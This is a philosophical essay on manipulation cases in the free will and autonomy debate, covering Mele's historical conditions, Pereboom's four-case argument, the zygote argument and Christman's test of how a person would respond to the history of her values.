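Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers take a position between the two kinds of requirement. Mele quotes Haji's summary that someone with no past can be responsible, but anyone with a past needs one of the right kind. Gerald Taylor (2015) explains in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive* that, on their view, each person has an evaluative scheme, made up of her standards for assessing reasons, her long-term goals, her principles for deliberating, and the motivation to act on all of these. Other people inevitably shape a child's initial scheme, and this influence is acceptable if it helps the child become a healthy,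 self-governing adult. Changes to an adult's evolved scheme are acceptable only if they arise from that scheme or, after suitable deliberation, are permitted by it.

On this account, Beth's new motives are not authentic, because the dean bypassed the scheme she already had. Ann's may well be authentic, even though her parents and teachers influenced her before she could judge their influence. This is a useful answer to the complaint that nobody chooses her starting point, since it explains why the same kind of interference can be harmless in early childhood and objectionable in adulthood. A drawback is that the account relies on some prior idea of what a self-governing adult is like, since leading to self-government is what makes an upbringing acceptable.

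Children also pose a problem for Mele. He imagines Mike, a badly behaved boy whose manipulators give him a nice boy's values overnight. The next morning, Mike is kind to a playmate. Mike is too young to have a long-standing system of values, so NFMR doesn't apply to him. Mele is still strongly disinclined to give him credit, because the new values are so unlike the old ones and Mike would have had no chance of being kind without them. Mele thinks an ordinary child performing his first responsible act is different, because that child has already had some control over his values by learning from the consequences of his actions.

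Cyr doesn't see why the ordinary child's earlier control should matter. By hypothesis, it fell short of what responsibility requires, so neither boy is responsible for the values he acts on. If one is responsible for what he does next, Cyr thinks the other is too. Mele replies in *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020) that Cyr's argument fails, but by this stage the two are mostly reporting different intuitions.

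### The psychologists and the storm

Natalie is just as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house one night and changes her values in much the same way. She wakes up, thinks it over, and kills her neighbor. Nobody implanted her new values. But if she is no more responsible than Sally, then Sally is probably excused because of the process that changed her values, not because other people set it going. De Marco and Cyr note that we might otherwise excuse Sally only because the psychologists seem so much guiltier, a possible distraction that Natalie's case removes because it involves no psychologists.

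*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) compares accounts that appeal to bypassing with accounts that appeal to the manipulator. Bypassing accounts treat Sally and Natalie alike. Manipulator-focused accounts start from the idea that being subject to another person's will is special, and their defenders often accept that Natalie is responsible.

They disagree about what makes manipulation special. Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame for an act if someone else effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about. Gideon Yaffe emphasizes that a manipulator, unlike bad luck, keeps track of his victim and would put her back on course if she strayed, so fewer lives are open to her. Marcela Herdova thinks the victim has become a tool. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the causal source of an act, the earlier factor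 whose connection with the act holds up best as circumstances vary. If the manipulator is powerful enough, that factor is his decision rather than the victim's.

De Marco and Cyr test these accounts with cases in which the manipulators die or make mistakes. If the psychologists die as soon as they finish with Sally, nobody is left to intervene if she departs from their plan, but she seems no more responsible than before. Suppose instead that they botch the operation and she kills Henry, another neighbor, or that they had the wrong address and meant to operate on someone else. In both cases nobody intended what she does, so Waller's account no longer reduces her blame, although the change in her is just as drastic.

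The manipulator's skill also causes problems for Deery and Nahmias's account. A novice neurosurgeon turns a sweet woman called Nelida into a killer on his first attempt, by luck, and fails with everyone after her. Because the connection between his decision and her act was so fragile, Deery and Nahmias would have to locate the source of the killing in Nelida. Their account gives an even odder result in another case. Mac is driving with a value-changing machine when a coffee cup falls on the button and transforms Claudia, a passenger on a passing bus, who then commits a murder. Whether Claudia is responsible may depend on whether Mac had been planning to use the machine on her later anyway.

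Bypassing accounts handle all of these cases. They have trouble with Ernie, whom a goddess designed before he existed, because he had no capacities for her to bypass. Anyone who thinks that Ernie isn't responsible needs a different explanation. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing account has counterintuitive implications, but that a much wider variety of cases than Natalie's supports bypassing. Bypassing does look like the better explanation for people like Sally and Beth, who had adult values of their own to lose. They can resent a manipulator, but it is hard to see how the new values would be any more theirs if the same change had happened without one.

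Xiaofei Liu argues that cases without a manipulator count against bypassing accounts. Liu imagines a man whose character and thinking are partly shaped by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. If he isn't responsible, Liu argues, neither is anyone in a deterministic world, and if he is, he would still be responsible if a manipulator controlled the machine. De Marco replies that the man's responsibility depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly reverse his values, as in NFMR, he differs from ordinary people whether or not anyone sent them. If they merely prompt him, as a friend's provoking remark might, it isn't very counterintuitive to hold him responsible, with or without a manipulator.

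### What disclosure could change

NFMR has no clause about what the agent knows. Suppose that Sally learns of the manipulation from the psychologists' file at breakfast, isn't troubled by it, and kills George at noon. Her old values ruled this out, she was responsible for having them, and the manipulation is still very recent. She may be glad of it now, but she never consented to it. Mele doesn't discuss such a case, but as long as his fourth condition also holds, NFMR implies that she still isn't responsible. That is hard to accept, because this Sally, unlike the original, has had a chance to ask herself whether she wants to go along with what the psychologists did.

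Disclosure could still make a difference indirectly. The psychologists erased the values that competed with Chuck's, but Sally may have kept others, such as a lifelong dislike of being fooled. If the file stirs up that dislike, and the dislike helps make her able to leave George alone, her ability no longer depends only on values the psychologists gave her. De Marco observes that a person with a surviving value of this kind may not meet Mele's conditions. NFMR would then no longer rule out Sally's being responsible, though she might still not be.

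Fischer and Ravizza come closest to discussing disclosure directly. Bratman imagined a neurosurgeon secretly giving him a well-ordered set of desires that responds strongly to reasons. They answer that he would not be responsible for acting on it, "at least not at first". He might take responsibility later, perhaps even soon after the operation, and this "might involve coming to find out about the surgery" and accepting the result. They don't say that finding out is necessary, or explain what it would add. It may improve the person's evidence. Before she reads the file, Sally sees herself as a fair target of resentment partly because she thinks she has had a moral insight. If she still sees herself that way after reading it, she does so knowing the facts.

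So two historical accounts can imply opposite verdicts about the same person at the same time. If Sally accepts her new values after reading the file, Fischer and Ravizza's remarks suggest that the values could become hers within hours, while Mele's conditions may still excuse her. This is because Fischer and Ravizza's requirement is positive, so Sally can do something to make the values her own, whereas Mele's is negative, so she can only wait until the manipulation no longer counts against her owning them.

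Mele thinks that a value's implanted origin can stop mattering. He allows that people are sometimes responsible for acting on implanted values, and in his 2020 reply to Cyr he continues Beth's story. After a year of hard philosophical work, she has come to "reflectively embrace and identify with" the values that the brainwashers gave her, because they support what she has always valued most, which the brainwashers left unchanged. As Cyr reports the story, the change depends on her experience and her surviving values, not on any discovery about the dean.

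Cyr asks why Beth couldn't have embraced the new values on the first evening, and objects that Mele gives no full account of when or how responsibility returns. On Cyr's own view, which he calls history-sensitive structuralism, Beth is responsible from the start, but much less so than Ann, and she becomes more responsible as she reflects on her values and reshapes them. This neatly explains the gradual recovery of responsibility, but it also implies that Beth deserves a little credit for the manuscript on the first evening, and that Sally deserves a little blame for what she does to George.

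Reflection alone may not be enough, either. Taylor imagines that the dean's team arranges for Beth to adopt her new way of life only after a year of careful thought, and she still seems to have been steered. He infers from Haji and Cuypers's account that a manipulated person can recover only if she assesses her new values using values that the manipulators left alone. Sarah Buss holds that a manipulated person may come to have a new identity with time, perhaps not much time, and then governs herself again. Taylor agrees that recovery is possible but thinks Buss says too little about how it happens, and he means his condition to complete her account. On Buss's account alone, it seems Sally could recover without the file or any reflection on it.

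If Taylor is right, Beth's prospects are much better than Sally's. Beth was already a philosopher before the dean intervened, and she can judge whether the extra hours are worth it partly by standards she had all along. However carefully Sally examines her wish to kill George, she will be relying mostly on values copied from Chuck.

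## Pereboom's four-case argument and the replies to it

Historical theorists excuse Sally because the psychologists did something to her that nobody did to Chuck. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher at Cornell University, would excuse Chuck too. He thinks that if causes beyond our control determine what we do, none of us deserves blame for anything. His main argument for this starts with neuroscientists manipulating a man, then changes the story step by step until he is an ordinary person.

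In *Free Will, Love, and Anger* (2009), Pereboom explains that a person is responsible in his sense only if she would deserve blame just because she did something she understood to be wrong. He calls this basic desert. It isn't enough that blaming her would have good effects, or that people would agree to rules that allow it. A parent who scolds a toddler to teach him not to bite needn't think the toddler deserves it in this sense.

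### Plum's four lives

In all four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. Pereboom has changed Case 1 over the years. In the version from *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states with radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will lead him to decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.

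In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason egoistically often, though not always, so he is bound to kill White in the circumstances he now faces. Nobody interferes with him on the day. In Case 3, his family and community produce the same character through rigorous training that he is too young to prevent or change. In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. He is just as egoistic as before, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same decision.

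Plum also meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for free action. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, lists five, and Pereboom means all of them to hold in every case:

- Plum acts in character, since he is often selfish (a condition from David Hume).
- No irresistible desire forces him to act (Hume and A. J. Ayer).
- He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on (Frankfurt).
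- His reasoning responds to reasons, in that he would have decided differently in some situations where his reasons were different (Fischer and Ravizza).
- He can understand moral reasons, and he usually acts on them when the selfish reasons against them are weak (R. Jay Wallace).

If Plum still isn't responsible in Case 1, then meeting all five conditions isn't enough for responsibility.

Plum isn't much like Sally, though, because the condition about character requires him to have been selfish already. The button strengthens that tendency rather than giving him a new value. Case 1 is therefore more relevant to control over a single decision than to the ownership of implanted values.

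### With and without an explanation

As De Marco and Cyr set them out, many manipulation arguments need only two premises: the victim isn't responsible, and he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom claims that no difference between one case and the next could explain why Plum would be responsible in one but not in the other. He argues that the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in the first three cases is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision. Since this is also true in Case 4, he concludes that Plum isn't responsible there either.

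An obvious objection is that other people shape Plum in the first three cases but not in the fourth. William Lycan suggested that in such stories we object to the victim being someone else's puppet. Pereboom replies with a case in which a machine that formed spontaneously, without a designer, does the neuroscientists' work. If Plum still isn't responsible, the manipulators' intentions can't be the reason. A compatibilist could add a rule that excuses victims of machines too, but Pereboom thinks the only motive for it would be to save compatibilism.

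Matheson (*In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, 2015) thinks this extra case makes the appeal to the best explanation unnecessary. If the machine shows that manipulators are irrelevant, and nothing else separates the cases, then Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, whatever the explanation.

If no determined agent is responsible, compatibilism is false, but it doesn't follow that determinism is what takes responsibility away. Kristin Mickelson stresses this point in her chapter on the argument in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* (2017). No fish in a polluted lake can sing, for example, but the pollution isn't what prevents it. Mickelson and Neil Levy think the real problem is luck in how each of us is constituted, which would rule out free action in every possible world, deterministic or not. So Pereboom needs the explanatory step if he wants to show that determinism in particular takes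 responsibility away.

Pereboom aims the argument mainly at people who haven't yet taken a side and who may not have grasped what determinism would mean for them. He doesn't claim that it compels anyone, and he won't call a compatibilist irrational for considering the cases and still thinking Plum is responsible.

Philosophers sort the replies into hard-line and soft-line ones, terms that Michael McKenna adopted from Robert Kane. A hard-line reply accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. A soft-line reply agrees with Pereboom that he isn't, but finds a relevant difference between him and an ordinary person.

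### The trouble with Case 1

In Pereboom's 2001 version of Case 1, the neuroscientists created Plum and produce his every state from moment to moment. Demetriou, who now publishes as Kristin Mickelson, pointed out that Plum and the neuroscientists then seem to be competing for control of the same states. If Plum has control, the manipulation is harmless and a compatibilist can hold him responsible. If the neuroscientists have control, they produce each of his thoughts directly, and his earlier thoughts do nothing to bring about his later ones. Plum would then not be an agent at all, which is reason enough to excuse him without appealing to determinism.

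Matheson replies that the neuroscientists would have no reason to cut the links between Plum's thoughts. It would be easier for them to let each thought help produce the next and supply whatever is missing, as a friend may have to keep badgering you to do something you have already agreed to do. They would need feedback from his brain to know when to step in. Demetriou had objected that, even with feedback, the neuroscientists would still be free to choose which button to press. Matheson asks whether this freedom is compatible with determinism. If it is, Plum's states might determine which buttons they press. If it isn't, the compatibilist has credited the neuroscientists with a better kind of freedom than the one she says is enough for the rest of us.

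This does seem to give Matheson the one coherent reading he needs, on which Plum is still an agent. But the more Plum's own thoughts contribute to his decision, the more the neuroscientists resemble the badgering friend, and we don't usually excuse people because a friend pressured them.

Pereboom instead rewrote the case so that the neuroscientists influence Plum only once, and briefly. He notes that brief outside influences affect us constantly. Disappointing news makes people behave worse, and a disgusting smell can make them judge others more harshly, but nobody thinks they stop being agents.

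He also adds details to answer two objections. John Martin Fischer suspected that readers were assuming the induced egoism was irresistible. Pereboom therefore supposes that it takes exactly 15 "egoistic strength units" to guarantee the decision, and that the neuroscientists induce exactly 15 because the units are expensive. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, it would have taken 16, so 15 would have failed. Eddy Nahmias worried that we expect manipulators to increase their influence whenever they meet resistance, which blind natural causes don't do. Pereboom replies that we can suppose their equipment can't induce more than 15 units.

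The new Case 1 is more coherent, but Matheson thinks it makes the argument much weaker. A boost in selfishness is like a bad mood, and we often blame people for what they do in bad moods. Pereboom advises anyone whose intuition wavers to remember that the neuroscientists correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the killing, and then induced them. It is hard to tell whether this reminder works because the decision was guaranteed or because somebody meant to guarantee it. In Case 4 the decision is also guaranteed, but nobody meant to guarantee it.

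Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that even in the new version Plum doesn't really decide anything. He relies on a well-known problem about action. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement, but in the wrong way, so he didn't drop the man intentionally. Something similar can happen when a person's intentions cause his movements through someone else's intentions. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and produces the matching movements in that person's body.

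According to Buckareff, an intentional action has to begin with the agent's own intention, and the agent has to guide the process from there to its end. Plum forms his own intention to make up his mind about White. But he fails the second condition because the neuroscientists then steer the process to the result they want, which nobody else does in Case 4.

But the everyday influences Pereboom mentions can also be deliberate. If a rival releases a foul smell in a courtroom because he knows it will make the judge harsher, the judge still passes the sentence. Buckareff could reply that the smell guarantees nothing, but then the guarantee seems to be what matters, and determinism provides that too. Buckareff also acknowledges that his argument covers only Case 1, and Pereboom has said that Case 2 could serve as the starting point. His argument wouldn't excuse Sally either, since the psychologists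 had finished before she began to deliberate.

### Ernie and the goddess

Mele's zygote argument, like Case 2, involves a manipulator who intervenes only at the beginning. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From her complete knowledge of the world's state and laws, she works out that if she creates a particular zygote in a woman named Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action thirty years later will bring the event about. She creates the zygote, and Ernie grows up, thinks the matter over, and acts as she predicted.

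Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible. His zygote develops as any other would, and it is hard to see why his responsibility should depend on whether Diana made it for a purpose. If it doesn't, and Ernie isn't responsible, then nobody in a deterministic world is.

Replies based on bypassing don't help here, because Ernie has no capacities for Diana to bypass when she acts. The capacities he later develops work normally, and he uses them to form his values just as other people do. De Marco and Cyr describe this as an example of a general worry about soft-line replies. Whenever a compatibilist names a condition that some victim fails to meet, an opponent can try to build a new case in which the victim meets it.

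However, a compatibilist can reply differently to different cases. Fischer accepts that Plum is responsible in Case 2, where he is designed at the start of his life, but not in Case 1. Someone could likewise excuse Sally, who lost the values she held as an adult, and hold Ernie responsible. This combination looks stable, since Sally's excuse depends on what the psychologists did to an existing person, not on whether someone planned her life.

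In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Patrick Todd says he thinks Ernie also lacks the freedom to do otherwise. He asks why Diana isn't nervous, since if she had given Ernie that freedom, she ought to worry that he might use it. Todd finds the intuition that Ernie couldn't have done otherwise stronger than the intuition that Ernie isn't responsible. Anyone who shares the first intuition but still wants to hold Ernie responsible must deny, as Frankfurt did, that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

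### Holding Plum responsible

McKenna takes the hard line and runs Pereboom's argument backwards, starting with Case 4. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that Plum isn't responsible in that case, and so should be agnostic. If the four cases don't differ in any relevant way, that person should be agnostic about Case 1 as well. McKenna adds that some real people, such as new parents and religious converts, undergo radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled, and that we don't usually stop holding them responsible. He also suggests that our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices, so we shouldn't expect them to be decisive about situations as strange as Plum's.

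Pereboom replies that we have no right to give priority to our intuitions about ordinary cases. McKenna's reversal does seem to have a limited effect, because someone who has a firm judgment about Case 1 and is agnostic about Case 4 can reasonably let the first case settle the second. His argument works best for people who were already unsure about Case 1. There may be more of them since Pereboom replaced moment-to-moment control with a single push of a button.

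De Marco and Cyr also mention a hard-line reply by Sofia Jeppsson, who tries to change the intuition that Plum is not responsible. In *Star Trek: Voyager*, a computer program called the Doctor worries that he deserves no praise for saving a man's life because he was only following his program. Jeppsson suspects that viewers praise him anyway, because they have spent hours seeing his choices from his point of view. A philosopher's short description, by contrast, makes Plum's reasoning look mechanical.

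Jeppsson then supposes that Plum, as he is in Case 2, knows that neuroscientists programmed him. He wants White's money but doesn't take murder lightly. Knowing about the program doesn't help him decide, because it applies equally to whatever he does. If he tells himself that his choice is a sham and does nothing, he has chosen to spare White, and the program has produced that choice too. So he has to set the program aside and weigh his reasons. Jeppsson argues that we should usually look at other people's choices in the same way, because treating a choice as the output of causes demeans the person who made it. She also argues that people seem responsible when we look at their choices this way.

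The part about deliberation is convincing. It's less clear that the best perspective for talking to someone, or for making up one's own mind, is also the best for judging what someone deserves. A judge may need to know things that were no use to the defendant when he was deciding what to do. Jeppsson answers that a harsh childhood, for example, matters only because it can make acting well difficult, and that we can appreciate the difficulty by putting ourselves in the person's place. But she makes an exception for sudden change. A kind man who learns that neuroscientists will make him selfish for a week has reason to warn people or have himself locked up, though he would have the same reason if an illness were about to change him. Sally could never have taken such precautions.

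### Less blame instead of none

Todd's second argument relies on a smaller concession. Suppose you see Plum kill White and rate his blameworthiness at 7 out of 10. You then learn that neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life. Perhaps you lower your rating to 4 rather than to zero. Todd thinks an opponent of compatibilism needs only this reduction. If Plum deserves less blame because of the programming, and the programming doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary determinism, then determinism itself reduces blame.

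A compatibilist might say that this does no harm, because reduced blame is still blame. De Marco and Cyr report that Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney both give this reply, and *Manipulation and mitigation* takes the exchange between Todd and Tierney further. Todd challenges them to say what about determinism reduces blame without removing it. He thinks they can't say that our characters result partly from factors beyond our control, because if determinism is true, our characters result entirely from such factors, and if partial influence reduces blame, total influence should remove it.

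That last step is open to question, because even if outside causes determine everything about a person, she may find it more or less difficult to act well. Compatibilists can also reject Todd's starting point and leave the rating at 7. Those who think, as Cyr does, that Sally or Beth deserves only a little blame or credit aren't committed to reducing Plum's blame. Their reasons concern an adult whose values changed overnight, and nothing like that happens to Plum in Case 2.

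In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), Todd asks whether manipulators could blame their victim. He imagines that God creates a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will kill a man named Jones. It seems absurd for God to blame Ernie. A compatibilist has to say that Ernie is to blame but that God has no standing to blame him, as a hypocrite has no standing to criticize. Todd argues that none of the usual reasons for losing standing applies to God, and concludes that Ernie isn't to blame.

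In *Manipulation Arguments and the Standing to Blame*, Matt King objects that people can lose the standing to blame without being blameworthy themselves. He also points out that it is especially wrong for God to blame Ernie. If Ernie simply weren't blameworthy, it would be just as wrong for anyone else to blame him, so Todd's explanation doesn't account for this difference.

### Manipulation without determinism

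Mele showed that we still tend to excuse Sally when there is a tiny chance she will break down before she acts. De Marco and Cyr describe a more elaborate case, adapted from Mele. Paru is as sweet as Sally was, but she dislikes her twin neighbors, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators change her as the psychologists changed Sally. The next day, the past and the laws of nature do not determine whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker, or fall unconscious, and she kills Peter.

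If Paru isn't responsible, libertarians (incompatibilists who believe that people sometimes act freely) must explain why, since he seems to meet their requirements. King argues that they face a dilemma. If a libertarian says that manipulation excuses Paru, then manipulation is a relevant difference between its victims and ordinary people, and the argument against compatibilism fails. If she says instead that Paru isn't the true source of his action, she needs an account of being a source that rules out everyone in deterministic worlds without ruling out everyone else. A compatibilist has no reason to accept such an account unless she already doubts compatibilism.

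Stephen Kearns offers a similar dilemma that doesn't depend on indeterminism. If the manipulation takes away the victim's responsibility, it's a relevant difference. If it doesn't, we should be able to leave it out and still feel that the person isn't responsible, but Kearns finds that the intuition then disappears.

Todd answers that manipulation might be essential to producing the intuition without being what makes it true. Matheson doubts that this is even coherent, because you should drop a belief once you learn that your only evidence for it has nothing to do with its truth. Todd's idea is more reasonable than this objection suggests. A dye can make a cell wall visible without being part of the wall, and Pereboom says he uses manipulation in much this way, to make us notice what determinism involves. But we can check what a dye shows by other means, whereas the only way to check the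 intuition about Plum is to remove the manipulators and see whether we still have it. This is why the case of the undesigned machine matters so much.

Pereboom avoids the libertarians' problem because he thinks this sort of indeterminism wouldn't make us responsible either. He thinks we might be responsible if we were agent-causes, beings who can cause decisions without being determined to, but that our best physical theories make it not credible that we are. But Paru's case makes his explanatory step harder, because if she isn't responsible, determinism can't be the whole explanation of why manipulated people aren't. The libertarians also have some defense, since De Marco and Cyr know of only one indeterministic case modeled on Ernie instead of Sally and think such cases are hard to construct. The zygote argument may therefore survive even if arguments from adult victims don't.

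### Ownership without desert

Even if Pereboom is right that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, his argument doesn't show that nobody's values are really her own, or that Sally's new cruelty is as much her own as her old kindness was.

If Sally lives in a deterministic world, causes beyond her control determined both her kindness and the cruelty that replaced it. So if the cruelty seems foreign to her and the kindness doesn't, determinism can't explain the difference. The explanation must be something that applies to only one of the two, such as the way the psychologists bypassed her judgment, or how little the cruelty has to do with the rest of her life. Neither of these is present in Case 4. So even someone who accepts Pereboom's conclusion about blame can't similarly conclude from Sally's case that other people don't own their values. One could insist that a person owns a value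 only if she is its ultimate source, in which case perhaps nobody owns any values, but that requires much more than governing oneself by the value.

Pereboom himself is willing to accept that a person can own the reasoning behind an act without deserving blame for it. In his reply to Fischer, he argues that Plum owns his practical reasoning in Case 1 about as much as in Case 2. When someone behaves badly after hearing that the home team lost, we don't say that the reasoning behind her behavior wasn't hers. Pereboom is arguing on Fischer's terms here, but his argument only makes sense if ownership and blame can be separated.

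He also thinks most of what we care about would survive. Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* reports that the 2014 book defends an account of deliberation for people who believe causes determine their actions. Roughly, you can weigh your options sensibly as long as you don't already know which you will choose and you believe your choice depends on your thinking. Fischer, who rejects Pereboom's scepticism, concedes in his *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom* that the view is less bad than it sounds, and even finds it attractive.

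Pereboom's view also leaves room for regret. He borrows Hilary Bok's comparison between the pain of having done wrong and heartbreak. We naturally feel this pain when we see that we have failed something we care about; we don't inflict it on ourselves as a deserved punishment. A person can also resolve to do better. Forgiving a friend can mean no longer treating what he did as a reason to weaken the friendship, and we can be thankful to a small child for a kindness without thinking that she deserves credit for it.

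Love depends on free will even less, since parents rarely decide to love their children. Some couples deliberately renew their commitment, as Søren Kierkegaard recommended, but Pereboom thinks this is valuable because it expresses what they deeply care about, and he can't see what basic desert would add.

The main loss is moral anger, which presupposes that its target deserves it. Shaun Nichols objects that losing it would be serious, and cites an experiment in which groups of players could contribute money to a common fund. After ten rounds without punishment, contributions had fallen below 20%. When players could pay to have others fined, contributions jumped to over 60% and soon reached 90%. The experimenters thought anger made people pay for the fines. Pereboom accepts that fear of angry people makes us cooperate, but replies that anger is a crude tool, that Nichols doesn't count the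 harm it does, and that sadness, concern and moral resolve can often replace it. In his 2021 book, *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, he replaces anger with a stance of moral protest.

### What a sceptic can tell Sally

Sally has read the psychologists' file and still wants to kill George. Pereboom would tell her that she won't deserve blame in the basic sense if she does it, but that she still isn't permitted to, because killing George would be terrible. He accepts that "you ought not to do this", taken as a demand, implies that you are able not to do it, and determinism may rule that out. But he thinks we can also use "ought" to recommend what would be good, when the recommendation might help to bring it about. It might help with Sally because she can still respond to moral reasons a little. If she doesn't listen, others may lock her up to protect George, on the same grounds as they would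 quarantine someone with a dangerous disease.

However, Pereboom's view gives her no reason to give up the desire to kill George. It implies that causes beyond her control produced all her values, including her old kindness and any disgust she now feels at what the psychologists did. If that were a reason to drop one of them, it would be a reason to drop them all. She also can't justify keeping the desire by saying that everyone's values come from somewhere. Even as a sceptic, she still has to ask, like Jeppsson's Plum, whether there is any reason to kill George.

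In discussing love, Pereboom makes a point about origins that could help. Suppose a woman makes you love her by putting a potion in your coffee and manipulating your brain so that you don't notice her flaws. That is clearly objectionable. Now suppose you have always overlooked people's kindness and fallen for those who harm you, and her drug removes this tendency, so that you see how kind she is and come to love her. Pereboom asks how bad that would be. She causes your love without asking you in both cases, so he concludes that the first must be objectionable because of how she does it, not because she determines what you feel.

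Beth can ask the same question about the dean. If his brainwashers had only cured her of a habit that kept her from seeing what was interesting in a manuscript, the sceptic would find little wrong with her new enthusiasm, whatever he thought of the dean. But they also removed the values that competed with philosophy, and in that respect their intervention is more like the potion.

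## The test of how the person would respond to the history

John Christman, a political philosopher, holds that Beth's new love of work is her own if she could accept it after learning how the dean's scheme produced it. The importance of the brainwashing therefore depends on her response to it. A structural theorist thinks the brainwashing is irrelevant as long as she endorses the resulting value, while Mele thinks it can count against the value whatever she makes of it. Disclosure has an unusually large role in Christman's account, because learning how she came to have a value may also show a person whether it was ever hers.

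This view can allow that values instilled by an ordinary upbringing are a person's own, which is one of its attractions. In *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Killmister describes Julie, a young woman who leaves her much older boyfriend after he suggests that larger breasts would make her more attractive. Suppose Julie acts on a conviction that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks. Her parents instilled it before she could assess it, and she couldn't shed it now. Killmister argues that Mele's 1995 account wrongly implies that this conviction isn't Julie's own. Julie approves of it, but her approval relies on a respect for reasons and evidence that her parents also instilled. If ownership depends instead on how Julie would respond to the story of her childhood, the conviction is hers unless that story would turn her against it.

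### From resisting the process to living with the result

Christman has defended two quite different versions of the test. The original comes from *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. She did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
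2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman requires the person to be only minimally rational. Her beliefs must not obviously contradict each other, and her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water.

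Sally was asleep while her desire to kill George developed. If she had been awake and understood what the psychologists were doing, she would have fought them, so the desire fails the test. Nothing she thinks at breakfast can change this, because the test concerns how she would have responded during the night. She could learn from the psychologists' file that the desire isn't hers, but it would fail even if she were delighted by it.

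Mele objected that a person can develop a desire autonomously and later be unable to get rid of it. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes his example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction directly. She succeeds. Later she realizes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had supposed and judges it best to get rid of the craving immediately, but she can't. Alice didn't resist developing this desire, since she worked to bring it about, but she clearly doesn't govern herself in continuing to have it. Mele therefore proposed the further condition that someone autonomously possesses a desire over a period only if she can shed it during that time or doesn't rationally judge it best to do so.

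Christman himself pointed out another problem in his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). He might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods his teacher used. A pupil like that might well have resisted the lessons, yet it would be odd to conclude that his love of playing isn't his own.

Christman avoids both problems in his later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, by asking instead how the person would relate to the value itself now, in light of its history. If she would feel deeply alienated from it, she isn't autonomous with respect to it. Alienation, as he describes it, involves feeling bad about the trait, feeling constricted by it as if by an outside force, and being less than fully moved by it. It also involves wanting to reject the trait, change it as far as possible and resist its effects. Alice is alienated from her craving, but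 the pianist isn't alienated from his playing.

Christman's example is a woman who remains devoted to a revolutionary cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, though she no longer remembers it. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. By contrast, someone may think his parents were too strict and still accept how he turned out. Christman doesn't require the wholeheartedness that Frankfurt wanted, because he thinks some inner conflict is inevitable and perhaps even healthy.

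Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the fullest statement of the test, from Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. The person must be competent to act on the value and generally able to reflect on it. We then imagine her reflecting critically on it for a sustained period, under various conditions, with an adequate description of its history and nothing distorting her thinking. The value passes if she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an "acceptable autobiographical narrative".

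### What Sally's reaction would show

Suppose Sally reads the file and comes to see her wish to kill George as something foreign that she must get rid of. On the later test, the wish wasn't hers even when she woke up, because she would have disowned it then if she had known its history. Unlike a structural theorist, Christman could therefore deny that the wish was hers even if she had killed George before seeing the file. He would be relying on how she would have reacted to it.

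If Sally is unmoved by the file and nothing has distorted her thinking, the wish is hers. The 1991 verdict was the opposite, although the psychologists did the same thing to her.

If nobody ever tells Sally the history of her values, it is hard to establish how she would have felt about it. A reviewer of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement, because someone who has never questioned anything can still pass. The reviewer adds that it lets other people decide how she would respond, which fits badly with Christman's insistence that people should speak for themselves. Telling Sally the history largely removes this difficulty, because she can then do the reflecting herself.

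But her first reaction may not be the one that counts. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman admits that accidental factors could affect the outcome of a hypothetical test. Sally might recoil if a gloating psychologist hands her the file but not if a kindly doctor does. Requiring sustained reflection under varied conditions should reduce this problem, but then neither Sally nor anyone else can know the answer right away.

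A person's reflections can also be less authentic than the feelings she is reflecting on. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's Jude, who is in love with his cousin Sue but still married to another woman. When Jude thinks about his feelings, his Christian upbringing leads him to describe them as mere friendly concern. Beth might likewise tell everyone that her love of philosophy now disgusts her, because she thinks a brainwashed person ought to feel that way, yet still be excited whenever a manuscript arrives. Or she might examine her enthusiasm so often that some of it wears off, but this isn't alienation unless she also wants to be rid of what remains.

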